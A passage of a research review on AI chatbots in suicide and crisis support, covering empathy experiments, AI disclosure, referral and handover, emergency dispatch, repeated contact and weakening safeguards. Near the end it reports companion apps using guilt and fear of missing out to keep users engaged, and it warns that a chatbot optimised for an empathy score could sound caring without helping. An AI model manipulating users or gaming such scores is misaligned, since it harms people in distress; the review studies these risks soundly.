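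The label made no significant difference in the first experiment, but the researchers excluded 31% of the participants for misremembering their instructions, which suggests that many had barely noticed it. In the second, the label appeared on every page, and advice labelled as human scored higher for quality (3.91 versus 3.60 out of 5) and for seeming to share the friend's feelings (3.41 versus 3.08). The team used a strict 1% threshold for statistical significance. At the usual 5%, the label's effect would have been significant for all four ratings in that experiment, so the results conflict less with the earlier studies than the paper's conclusion suggests.

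### When people can choose who replies

Outside the laboratory, people usually know whether they are writing to a chatbot. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) therefore labelled every reply truthfully and let participants choose between a human and an AI. Across four studies, participants chose a human 57% to 62% of the time on average, but rated the AI's replies higher.

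In the last study, 148 people described situations from their own lives. They felt slightly more heard by ChatGPT than by a stranger, by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale. But each person rated the AI's reply to a problem they had chosen to take to an AI, and the human's reply to a different problem. People may know which problems suit which listener, and this could explain some of the difference.

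The quality of the human replies also matters. The AI's replies scored 0.84 points higher when student research assistants wrote the human replies, but only 0.21 higher in a study that used specially selected human replies, some from trained crisis responders. The scenarios also differed, but Wenger and colleagues think the better human replies explain the smaller gap.

The selected replies came from an earlier paper, *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025). In one experiment, volunteers from a Toronto crisis line replied to short descriptions of good and bad experiences. Readers rated the AI's replies more compassionate than the volunteers', by 0.83 points on a five-point scale when they didn't know who had written each reply and by 0.38 points when they did. However, the volunteers normally work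 by phone, and here they had only one written message to comfort someone they would never talk to.

Wenger's participants felt more heard when they thought the writer had made an effort, and they thought the AI had made more effort than the human writers had. A chatbot's words can evidently seem effortful even to people who know software wrote them.

### Whether the results apply in a crisis

These experiments relied on online volunteers and students, not people in crisis. Some of Yin's participants had serious troubles, such as a partner's injury in a road accident, but one was deciding whether to repair a truck. Festor's and Ovsyannikova's participants judged messages meant for someone else. Festor and colleagues say that people in acute need of empathy may react differently.

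The label could matter more in a crisis. Ines thinks everyone would be better off without her, and a reply from Mark is some evidence against that, because a stranger has given up part of his Sunday night to talk to her. The same reply from a chatbot is much weaker evidence. But the label could matter less to someone who feels ashamed and is relieved that no human is there, as some of Ajmani's respondents seem to have been.

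The experiments also measured reactions to a reply, usually within minutes, and not whether anyone became safer or told a friend. They show that words alone can produce much of the feeling of being heard, and that believing a human wrote them adds to it, especially to the sense that somebody cares. This gives the sceptics some support, but it doesn't show that a person in crisis needs a human to calm down.

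### Software that helps counsellors write

Before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation, researchers built software to help counsellors find the right words. Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues tested such a system at the Dutch 113 service in *Content-Based Recommender Support System for Counselors in a Suicide Prevention Chat Helpline* (2021). When a counsellor got stuck, the software compared the last five messages with 17,773 old chats and showed the ten most similar passages.

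Twenty-four counsellors tried the system in simulated chats, including one with someone who didn't want to burden others with their suicidal thoughts. On a scale from −3 (hindering) to 3 (useful), they rated the system −0.21 on average, the same as having no help. They rated written advice from a senior counsellor 1.46, and most copied it into their replies with little change. Under time pressure, they preferred specific advice to examples they had to interpret.

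Language models made specific suggestions much easier to produce. In a randomised trial published in 2023, Sharma and colleagues gave peer supporters AI suggestions as the supporters wrote to people seeking emotional support. According to the review *Human 2.0?*, the supporters expressed more empathy, particularly those who had struggled to do so, and showed no sign of over-relying on the tool. The result concerns what the supporters wrote, so it doesn't show that the recipients felt better.

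Models can now write the whole reply, and readers often prefer it to a crisis volunteer's, so a counsellor who only improves the wording is less necessary than in 2021. The stronger reasons for keeping a counsellor are that a person can take responsibility for decisions and that the texter knows somebody is reading.

But disclosing AI help may weaken the second of these benefits. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, a 2024 study by Reis, Reis and Kunde, readers rated medical advice labelled "human + AI" no more empathic than advice labelled "AI", and both somewhat less empathic than advice labelled "human". If texters react the same way, a service that openly uses AI drafts could lose some of the goodwill its counsellors earn, and a service that hides the drafts could lose it once texters found out.

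Software could also coach counsellors by estimating how much concern a texter perceives during the conversation. Buda and colleagues see promise in this but worry that counsellors rewarded for a high score would neglect whatever the software doesn't measure. A chatbot trained to maximise the same score could likewise learn to sound caring without becoming more useful.

### What a chatbot can honestly say

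Many people object to a chatbot that writes "I care about you". Wenger and colleagues describe the argument that AI has no feelings to share and no genuine motive to relieve suffering, so its expressions of empathy are fake and perhaps deceptive. The objection is especially strong in a crisis, when someone may decide to stay alive for another night because they believe somebody cares.

Others argue that what matters is whether the recipient feels comforted and understood. A chatbot doesn't get tired, and it is available to people who have no one else. People's expressions of kindness are often conventional too. A counsellor with three chats open may write "I'm so glad you reached out" without feeling much at that moment, and few people would call that a lie. Still, the counsellor can feel glad and has chosen to be there, and a user might wrongly assume the same of a chatbot.

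Neither argument justifies letting users think they are writing to a human. Ovsyannikova and colleagues stress that people should be able to make an informed choice about where their support comes from. Yin's results suggest that a chatbot is somewhat less effective when it discloses that it is an AI, but a person who discovers the deception later could feel betrayed at a time when they already trust very few people.

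Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI doesn't settle which caring sentences it should write. "That sounds lonely, carrying it without anyone at home knowing" shows understanding without claiming anything about the chatbot's own feelings. Mark's "I'm really glad you told me" makes such a claim, and "I've been there too" would be false from a chatbot. It could instead write "Telling someone was a hard thing to do", which is warm and true.

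A chatbot probably loses little by avoiding claims about its own feelings. Even human counsellors were rated as less concerned when they talked about themselves. In Rubin's studies, the AI label did the most harm to replies about sharing feelings and caring, and in Zhao's replication the label made no significant difference to how well people thought the writer understood them. Accurate understanding is therefore the most honest kind of empathy for a chatbot to express, and the kind least weakened when users know it comes from an AI.

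It is hard to decide how often a chatbot should remind users that it is software. The American Psychological Association wants regular reminders, but a reminder just after someone discloses suicidal thoughts could feel like a rejection. It seems reasonable for the chatbot to say clearly at the start that it is software, answer truthfully whenever the user asks, and correct the user if they seem to believe a person is there.

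### Testing words and belief in a crisis

Researchers can't ethically tell a person in crisis that a human wrote an AI's message. They could instead vary who replies and tell participants the truth about it. They would randomly assign consenting adults at lower risk to one of three groups. In the first, a counsellor would write every message. In the second, an AI would draft each message, and a counsellor would read the conversation and send the draft, changing it only for safety. In the third, the same AI would reply directly while a supervisor watched for danger.

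Everyone would rate their distress before and after the conversation, and again a week later. They would also say whether they felt anyone was concerned for them, and whether they had since talked to someone they knew.

The second and third groups would receive very similar words, so any difference between them would come mainly from knowing that a person had read the conversation and chosen to send the reply. If distress fell clearly more in the second group, the human would be providing something that better wording can't replace. If it fell equally in both, and by at least as much as in the first group, a chatbot's words would be enough for a single conversation with people at this level of risk.

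The third group might also perceive less concern but become just as calm. People would then value a human's concern but not need it in order to feel better, and the odds ratio of 24 would be a poor guide to what a chatbot can achieve. If the first group did better than both others, the cause could be the AI's wording or the disclosure of its help. A fourth group, in which counsellors could use AI suggestions but wrote every message themselves, would help show whether a service can use the software without losing what its counsellors provide.

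## Referral, handover and emergency intervention

Some people need help that only another person can give, even if a chatbot's words are enough for one conversation. Chatbots usually respond by naming a helpline, but research on referral, mostly from websites, apps and phone lines, suggests that many people who get a referral never follow it up.

### Naming a service, helping with contact and handing over

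Suppose Ines tells a chatbot that she sometimes has thoughts of suicide. The chatbot could give her the number of a crisis line. It could also help her make contact by explaining what happens after the first text, working out an opening sentence with her and giving her a link that opens the message ready to send. Or it could arrange a handover, with a human counsellor joining the conversation, if she agrees, before the chatbot leaves. Crisis services call this a warm handoff, or an attended transfer in a University of Chicago report on 988.

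If Ines gets only a crisis line's number, she has to decide to use it, wait for an answer and tell her story again to a stranger. With a handover, she only has to agree. But the company can give out a number at almost no cost, whereas it can offer a handover only when a counsellor is free at that moment.

Naming a service helps people who don't know it exists. *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* cites a 2023 national survey in which 47% of American adults in serious psychological distress had heard of 988. Only 6% had used it for themselves, or about one in eight of those who knew of it. The 988 number was less than a year old and not everyone in distress needs a crisis line, but a lack of information clearly wasn't the only obstacle to using it.

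### Two trials of overcoming reluctance

The website of the Dutch service 113 has an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts. About 3,800 people complete it each month and 70% of them score in the severe range, yet fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) tested whether answering people's doubts would bring more of them to a counsellor.

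The participants were site visitors aged 16 or over who had severe suicidal thoughts and had not said they were very likely to contact the helpline. Everyone picked a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. A control group then read the site's usual advice, and the other group read a message about the reason they had picked, with a quotation from someone who had sought help and two from counsellors. Both groups then chose between an "exit" button and a "helpline" button.

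Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who received the tailored message pressed the helpline button, compared with 35.7% of the control group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the margin of error makes a true gain of more than about four percentage points unlikely. People who read the tailored message rated themselves slightly more likely to contact the helpline later (2.78 against 2.55 on a five-point scale), but the helpline is anonymous, so the researchers couldn't find out whether they did.

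The participants' most common reason for holding back, which 27% picked, was that they didn't think their problems were serious enough. Yet their average score on the self-test was about 33 out of 50, and a score of 21 or more indicates severe suicidal thoughts.

An earlier trial had a more encouraging result. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, studied Koko, an app on which anonymous users support one another by text. Software identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, with human moderators handling the doubtful cases. All of them saw a list of crisis services for their country and problem. The app also asked about half of them how likely they were to use these services. Those who didn't answer "very likely" could open short replies to common worries. A user who feared a visit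 from the police, for example, could read that crisis lines rarely send them.

Some hours later, the app asked participants whether they had used a service, and 41% answered. Of those who answered, 48.9% in the group that got these questions and replies said they had, compared with 39.8% in the control group. If none of the people who didn't answer had used a service, the figures for the full groups would be 20.5% and 16.1%.

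Nobody checked these reports, and some are puzzling. Of the people who told the app they were not in crisis after it flagged them as in crisis, 41% later said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues think some had concealed a real crisis, but others may have given the answer they thought was expected. For more than two in five of the people who reported using a service, the data don't show which one. Morris is also a co-founder of Koko.

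### Why the trials may differ

One study measured whether people pressed a button within minutes, while the other asked them hours later whether they had used a service. The participants also differed, since the Dutch visitors had already found a suicide prevention service by themselves and Koko's users had come to talk to their peers. Among the Koko users who said they were unlikely to use a crisis service, 53% just wanted to chat and 43% didn't want anyone to call the police.

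A few sentences of fact can correct a mistaken belief about the police more easily than they can convince someone that their problems are serious enough. Many Koko users had said in earlier feedback that they weren't really in danger. The researchers left that reason out of the menu because they couldn't know whether it was mistaken and feared that arguing with it would put people off.

The most important difference between the trials may be their control groups. In the Dutch trial, everyone was asked how likely they were to contact the helpline and what was stopping them, and only the message afterwards varied. Koko's control group wasn't asked these questions. If being asked makes people reconsider, that effect would show up in Koko's trial but not in the Dutch one.

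This explanation would also fit the high use of the helpline button in both Dutch groups. About a third of those who finished pressed it, or 22% if all dropouts are counted as not pressing it, whereas fewer than 10% of ordinary test-takers go to the helpline page. But people who volunteer for a study may be more willing to seek help, and the helpline button is easy to notice on a page with only two buttons.

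Chance could explain much of the remaining difference, since a true gain of two to four percentage points would fit both trials. Chatbot makers should therefore expect little from better wording alone. It still seems sensible for a chatbot to ask what is stopping someone, because the answer shows whether they need a fact, help with the first message or a different kind of support.

### Who uses the care they are referred to

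Helpline counsellors refer many people to a therapist or clinic. Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (2012), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, interviewed 654 callers about two weeks after a counsellor had given them a referral. Of the 403 referred to mental health care, 51.6% had since used it, about a third of them somewhere other than where the counsellor suggested.

This average combines callers who were already in treatment when they rang with callers who were not. In the first group, 76.7% used mental health care afterwards, compared with 26.1% in the second, but many in the first group would presumably have kept their next appointment anyway. Callers also followed referrals back to a current or former provider more often (two-thirds did) than referrals to a new one (15.8%).

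Over half of the callers who hadn't used care thought the problem would pass or that they could handle it themselves, much like the Dutch visitors who thought their problems weren't serious enough. About a third mentioned money. Among callers in a non-suicidal crisis, 59.6% of those with health insurance used care, compared with 35.6% of those without. KFF expects federal policy changes to leave more Americans uninsured, so referrals may soon lead to care less often.

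Hoffberg and colleagues judged this study to be at high risk of bias. The researchers interviewed only about half of the eligible callers they knew of, and two weeks is a short time to get a first appointment. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the 26.1% might have sought care without a referral. Even so, the gap between familiar and new providers is large enough to be useful. Before a chatbot lists new services, it could ask whether the person already has a therapist or doctor, or has had one they trusted.

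### When the helper makes contact

Some crisis centres phone suicidal callers again instead of waiting for them to act on a referral. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2018), in *Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*, studied 550 callers whom counsellors at six centres had followed up. Of those interviewed, 79.6% said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves and 90.6% said it had kept them safe. Like most research on the calls themselves, the study had no comparison group.

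A controlled trial in northern France had a less favourable result. It covered 605 patients who had left emergency departments, some of whom got phone calls one month and three months later. Over 13 months, rates of further suicide attempts and deaths did not differ significantly between the patients who were called and those who had ordinary treatment. *Suicide Prevention and Follow-Up Services*, the review that describes the trial, suggests that patients' reluctance to accept follow-up may explain this. The calls also came later than those from the Lifeline, where many counsellors make a first safety check within 48 hours. A call that early might help more than one after a month.

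Helpers can also approach people who haven't contacted a service. Spahn and colleagues describe an Israeli project in which trained volunteers replied to suicidal posts on a question-and-answer site, offering support. Of 116 responses from the people who had posted, about 70% were positive, 16% mentioned something that made the offer hard to accept, and 10% were negative. These figures exclude people who ignored the volunteers, but an unsolicited message from a stranger evidently doesn't offend most people who answer it.

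### When services send emergency help

Under the 988 Lifeline's safety policy, counsellors must request an emergency response if someone at imminent risk remains unwilling or unable to take steps to stay safe, or if a suicide attempt is already under way. They must do this even without the person's consent. Wherever possible, they first try something less intrusive, such as a safety plan, a relative's help or a mobile crisis team, which brings mental health workers to the person.

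Such emergency dispatches happen in under 1% of Crisis Text Line's conversations, though its published figures differ. Crisis Text Line's *A Decade of Impact* (2023) puts 3% of conversations at imminent risk and reports that counsellors de-escalated 69% of these and requested emergency services for the rest, which works out at 0.9% of all conversations. In an older explanation, Crisis Text Line (2020) puts about 1% of conversations at imminent risk and says 40% of those end in a dispatch, or 0.4% of the total. Either dispatches became more common or the service changed how it counts.

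A small percentage can still mean many people. According to the 2023 report, counsellors de-escalated over 58,000 texters at imminent risk between 2019 and 2023. If that was 69% of all texters at imminent risk, the service asked for emergency help about 26,000 times.

The rates for 988 are similar. 988 Lifeline's *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters* says emergency services are involved in under 2% of calls, with the caller's consent in over half of those cases. CBS News reports that, among callers at imminent risk, about a quarter had emergency services sent with their consent and another quarter without it. These figures come from centres that chose or were obliged to report. The *Imminent Risk Data White Paper* (2024) from Vibrant Emotional Health, the non-profit that runs 988, warns that rates vary between studies and are hard to interpret.

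The most detailed evidence on these decisions comes from *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016), which draws on reports of 491 phone calls in 2012 that counsellors at eight centres judged to involve imminent risk. On 76.4% of the calls, the counsellor got the caller to cooperate in at least one step to keep them safe.

| What happened on imminent-risk calls | Share of calls |
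|---|---|
| Caller agreed to act at once to reduce the risk, for example through a safety plan | 43.6% |
| Caller agreed to follow-up from the centre | 28.9% |
| Caller agreed to involve a third party | 25.5% |
| Caller agreed to emergency services | 19.1% |
| Counsellor sent emergency services without consent | 24.6% |

A call could involve several of these steps, and on some calls the counsellor got the caller's cooperation for one step but took another without consent. Cooperation sometimes meant agreeing to have emergency services sent. On 39.1% of the calls, the counsellor thought the risk had fallen enough that no emergency response was needed. These are the counsellors' own accounts, and they knew what they were expected to do under the Lifeline's policy. Even so, people in grave danger often accept help when someone takes the time to plan it with them.

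### The argument over consent

Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for ending interventions without consent and investing more in crisis care that people agree to. Some of the harms of these interventions are undisputed. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* cites research in which police involvement led to arrests, injuries and shootings. 988 accepts that contact with emergency services can be traumatic and dangerous. Gould's team adds that such contact may deter people from seeking help again, and fear of the police already limits what some texters disclose.

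In a document on police intervention, 988 Lifeline (2024) acknowledges the effects of involuntary hospitalisation and the "questionable efficacy" of sending police to prevent suicide. It defends acting without consent mainly by arguing that suicidal people usually remain ambivalent to the end. On this argument, someone who contacts a service whose stated purpose is to prevent suicide has shown that part of them wants to live, and the counsellor is acting for that part.

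Failing to intervene can also harm callers. Gould and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers monitored 33 crisis calls from people whose suicide attempts were in progress. Emergency services were known to have been sent in six cases, and eight callers changed their minds. In the other 19, the researchers observed nothing that reduced the danger. The Lifeline wrote its policy on imminent risk partly in response to such findings.

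The case for acting without consent is strongest when a suicide attempt is under way, because the person may soon be unable to answer or change their mind. It is weaker when someone plans to make an attempt tomorrow, since the counsellor still has time to win their agreement. Gould's reports cover events only up to the end of the call, so they don't show how people fared after police or an ambulance arrived. Services could ask those people a month later whether they were safer and whether they would contact a crisis line again.

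988's argument from ambivalence applies poorly to general-purpose chatbots. A person who opens ChatGPT has not contacted a suicide prevention service, so their use of it is weak evidence of what they want to happen. In the earlier illustration, most of the alarms from a good detector on a general chatbot were false. If a chatbot company requests a dispatch, a trained person should first talk to the user and look for a step the user will accept.

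### What AI companies offer

The most common measure is a helpline message, either in the chatbot's reply or in a banner beside the conversation. A banner can appear even when the reply leaves the helpline out, as happens in some tests. Some companies also work with helpline directories. In 2025, for example, Anthropic added a banner to its Claude app that draws on ThroughLine, a company that lists crisis services in many countries.

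A good directory prevents errors such as giving an American number to someone in Kenya. But in the Koko trial, both groups had a list of services suited to their country and problem, and at most about half of either group reported using a service. A banner only names a service, which is the weakest of the three kinds of referral.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced an optional ChatGPT feature called Trusted Contact. A user names someone in advance, and the system alerts that person if it detects a serious safety risk. Unlike a handover, the alert does not bring a helper into the conversation.

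The feature is hard to find, according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). The reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, had never seen a notice about it while using ChatGPT, and neither had her editor or several other users. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it during set-up. When they asked the voice version about it, it first suggested that they were thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature doesn't yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

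Some research supports Trusted Contact. In Gould's study, callers agreed to involve a third party on a quarter of the imminent-risk calls. In focus groups with the psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts said they would like to choose such a contact while thinking clearly. Choosing in advance also avoids part of the dispute over consent, because the user decides who will be contacted and can pick a sister instead of the police.

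The feature may not reach the people who most need it. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, and she doubted that a chatbot could help them get past that belief. Ines might well decline to name her sister on the night she feels everyone would be better off without her. Others, like some of Ajmani's respondents, might have no one to name. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, would ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency, which OpenAI could do when people open an account.

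The contact will also need guidance, because few people know what to do with such an alert. A Canadian study that Spahn's team reviewed compared four support programmes for relatives and friends of suicidal men, including an information session, rapid referral and telephone support. According to the relatives and friends, the men's suicidal thoughts decreased, with no difference between the programmes. The study had no group without support, but a company could at least send clear advice with the alert.

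### What the laws require

Two state laws passed in 2025 require operators of companion chatbots, which people use for something like a social relationship, to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The protocol must include a notice that refers these users to a crisis service. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026.

California also makes operators publish their protocols. From July 2027, they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these referral notices they issued in the previous year.

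At a minimum, these laws require operators to name a crisis service. Neither requires them to help users contact one or to bring a human into the conversation. California's count will also be hard to interpret. It would rise if more users were in danger, if the software got better at detecting them or if it raised more false alarms, and it doesn't measure how many users contact a helpline.

### What companies would have to publish

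To show that people reach help, a company would have to track what happens after they see the referral notice. The table compares two designs, using invented numbers.

| | Number only | Help with the first message |
|---|---|---|
| Users shown a referral | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Tapped the link | 1,000 | 700 |
| Reached a counsellor | 400 | 500 |
| Exchanged at least ten messages | 250 | 400 |

California's report would show no difference between these designs. A company that published only taps would prefer the first, although the second brings more people into a real conversation. Companies should therefore publish all four figures, along with estimates of how many at-risk users their software misses and how many others it flags by mistake. For Trusted Contact, the equivalents would be how many users have named someone, how many alerts went out, how many contacts got in touch with the user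 and how many alerts were mistaken.

AI companies can't tell on their own how many of the people they refer reach a crisis service, but the service could count them without identifying anyone. Crisis Text Line already lets people start a conversation by texting different words, such as EMPATHY. If each company's link opened a text message containing a word unique to that company, the service could report how many people arrived through the link, how many left before a counsellor answered and how many stayed.

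Better referral would also put pressure on crisis lines. If 5% of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users in OpenAI's weekly estimate contacted one, crisis lines across many countries would have 60,000 extra conversations a week. In September 2025, 988 handled about 50,000 texts and chats a week, and KFF says that uncertain funding may affect what 988's centres can manage. A long queue could discourage someone from trying again, so companies that send people to crisis lines have good reason to help pay for counsellors.

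A crisis service and an AI company could test a handover. They would randomly assign consenting adults who had mentioned suicidal thoughts but weren't in immediate danger to receive the service's number, help writing a first message to it, or an offer to have a counsellor join the conversation. All participants could still contact any service. The main outcome would be whether they talked to a human helper within a day, and a survey a week later would ask about suicidal thoughts and any further care.

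About 1,800 people in each group would usually be enough to distinguish 10% from 13%, and far fewer would be needed if a handover made a large difference. Koko's users had agreed to research only through the app's general terms, and Jaroszewski and colleagues ask how much people should be told about such experiments. Participants in this experiment could instead agree to take part when they first set up the chatbot. If many more of them talked to someone when a counsellor joined, it would be hard to defend a banner with a phone number as an adequate response.

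## Repeated contact and long conversations

Crisis counsellors work towards ending each conversation, but a person can type to a chatbot until morning and return the next night. Nobody has good evidence on how months of this affect people in distress. However, crisis services have records of people who contact them repeatedly, and researchers have run trials in which people talked to a chatbot every day for several weeks.

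### People who return to crisis services

About a third of texters come back. In *Tracking and Profiling Repeated Users Over Time in Text-Based Counseling*, Xu, Chan and colleagues (2024) followed 26,910 users of Hong Kong's Open Up and found that 34.5% returned within a year. At Crisis Text Line, about 36% of the texters who rated their counsellor's concern had more than one conversation in the study year, and just under 2% had more than ten.

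The frequent texters did worse. Among suicidal texters with only one conversation, 3.9% felt more suicidal at the end of it, compared with 6.8% of those with two to ten conversations and 10.3% of those with more than ten. After adjusting for age, depression, isolation, risk level and other factors, Gould and colleagues estimated that the most frequent texters' odds of ending up more suicidal were 2.7 times those of one-time texters.

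This doesn't show that repeated contact harms people, because those with lasting troubles have more reason to write again. For example, say 4% of suicidal people with passing troubles and 10% of those with lasting troubles feel worse after any conversation, however often they have written before. If only people with lasting troubles write more than ten times, the result will look much like Gould's, even though the extra conversations had no effect. The adjustment for depression can't rule this out because it relied on two survey questions and a single cutoff. Of the texters with a score, 79% were above that cutoff, so the analysis treated moderately and severely depressed people alike.

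The order of events is also a problem. The researchers used each texter's first rated conversation but counted their conversations over the whole year. Someone who wrote fifteen times may have rated the second conversation, and the thirteen that followed can't have affected that rating. Some people may have come back often because an early conversation left them feeling worse.

Frequent texters were about as likely as one-time texters to feel that their counsellor was genuinely concerned (83.0% and 83.5%), so some frequent texters evidently needed more than a caring reply.

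Szlyk, Roth and Garcia-Perdomo, in *Engagement with crisis text line among subgroups of users who reported suicidality*, studied 122,909 people and found that one-time and repeat texters mostly raised similar issues. But counsellors' topic labels don't show how severe a problem is, and Open Up's repeat users had a higher suicide risk than its one-time users.

Xu's team sorted the repeat users into episodic, intermittent and persistent-intensive groups by how long they kept coming back, how many sessions they had and on how many days. Someone who writes several times during a bad month and then stops has probably used the service well. The researchers worry more about people who treat it as long-term support. They argue that counselling is supposed to help people manage by themselves, and that frequent help on demand may eventually undermine that aim.

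### How helplines respond to frequent callers

Telephone helplines have struggled with repeated contact for over fifty years. Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues (2016), in *Frequent callers to telephone helplines*, analysed 18 months of calls to Australia's Lifeline, the country's largest helpline. Frequent callers, roughly those who rang at least 20 times in a month, were 3% of callers but made 60% of the calls. They averaged about 95 calls each, compared with fewer than two for everyone else.

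The team also surveyed 69 frequent callers. Most (86%) said they regularly rang to let Lifeline know how they were feeling, 59% had nobody else to talk to, and 39% were in an immediate crisis. Of the 19 who gave longer interviews, 13 lived alone and 15 were unable to work. Some rang out of habit and found the urge hard to resist.

These callers still used professional care. In a separate sample of patients with depressive symptoms, frequent helpline users were more likely than other patients to see psychologists and psychiatrists and to use emergency departments. A chatbot that tells someone like this to seek professional help may be recommending care they already have.

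Helplines have tried limiting the number and length of calls, and giving a frequent caller one regular supporter. Both approaches reduced calls in the few studies that tested them, with weaker evidence that suicidal thoughts also decreased. Other ideas, such as individual care plans and ringing callers before they ring the helpline, had not been tested in trials when Pirkis's team reviewed the research up to 2012. Most of the studies were old, and many had small or unrepresentative samples.

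Pirkis and colleagues proposed a model that combines several of these ideas. A frequent caller could choose to have a specially trained supporter, calls at agreed times and better links to a family doctor. They had not yet tested the model.

Lifeline answered only 83% of its crisis calls in 2014, and it commissioned the research knowing that fewer calls from frequent callers would let more people through. But a person who stops calling may be coping better, or may be alone with the same thoughts. A chatbot company can't justify a limit on contact by citing a queue, so it would have to show that the limit benefits the user. The helpline studies barely examined that question.

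A chatbot with a memory resembles part of the Australian proposal, because the user doesn't have to start again with a stranger each time, but it lacks the agreed times and the link to a doctor. Following the American Psychological Association's advice to limit chatbots' memory might reduce attachment, but it would also remove this continuity.

### Trials of daily chatbot use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of prolonged chatbot use, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence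 on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences.

On average, people were slightly less lonely after four weeks but also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the holidays or the season might explain both changes.

In the trial's best-known result, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than others who had started at the same level. But the researchers didn't assign how much time each person spent. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of the breakup.

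The random assignment does allow comparisons between topics. People who discussed personal matters, such as what they were most grateful for, became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, those assigned non-personal topics were more dependent than those who chose their own. A company that looked for dependence only in emotional conversations could therefore miss some of it. These comparisons are weakened by the analysis adjusting for time spent talking, which the assigned topic itself affected.

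Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. They were mostly ordinary adults with moderate loneliness, and about half had full-time jobs. The trial therefore can't show what happens when a suicidal person talks to a chatbot for half the night.

A smaller trial, Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), assigned people to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games as a control. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial had 183 participants and that the word games were more habit-forming four weeks after it ended. So not everyone who tries a companion chatbot forms a habit, though people who seek one out because they are lonely may react differently from study participants.

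Research on people who chose a companion chatbot for themselves has mixed findings. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use to lower well-being and finds that less contact with other people partly explains the link. *CoMPASS* (2026) introduces a test of how chatbots respond to isolated and dependent users. It cites several studies that associate companion use with greater loneliness, but also one in which chatbots relieved loneliness about as much as human contact did.

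Some of the harm may come from how companies design these products. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used tactics such as guilt or the fear of missing out when a user said goodbye. These tactics kept people engaged longer. A crisis counsellor who used them on a texter would undermine the purpose of the service.

### Why safeguards can weaken

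A long conversation can also change how the chatbot behaves. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, for example, but give an unsafe answer many messages later. Saltz and Leibowicz report that Anthropic has also described difficulty keeping its models safe throughout a conversation.

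A chatbot's effort to comfort the user may lead it to cross boundaries gradually over a long conversation. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and Jiang (2026) tested three models in long mental health dialogues, using either a fixed series of messages or messages that adapted to the model's replies. They argue that this gradual change is now the main danger, rather than forbidden words, which filters catch easily. A test with only one message can't detect it.

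Harmful replies can also come early. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which simulated conversations based on real cases, 54.8% of the harmful replies came in the first two stages of a crisis, when the simulated users only hinted at their distress. This suggests that keeping conversations short would not prevent every failure. It doesn't prove that early replies were riskier, because the percentage also depends on how many replies each stage contained.

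Later in 2025, OpenAI said that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations and that the model's compliance with the company's rules on emotional dependence had risen from 50% to 97%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In the company's tests, the May updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several conversations.

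OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. A score above 95% can't rise by half, so the 2026 tests were probably harder than the earlier ones. Both sets of results measure replies in test conversations that the company chose, and they don't show whether users were safer.

The summaries also have a narrower purpose than a counsellor's notes. If Ines returned a week later, a summary might record that she had been thinking about suicide, which would help ChatGPT recognise a dangerous request. It isn't meant to record her plan to talk to her sister, so ChatGPT would need its ordinary memory to ask how that went.

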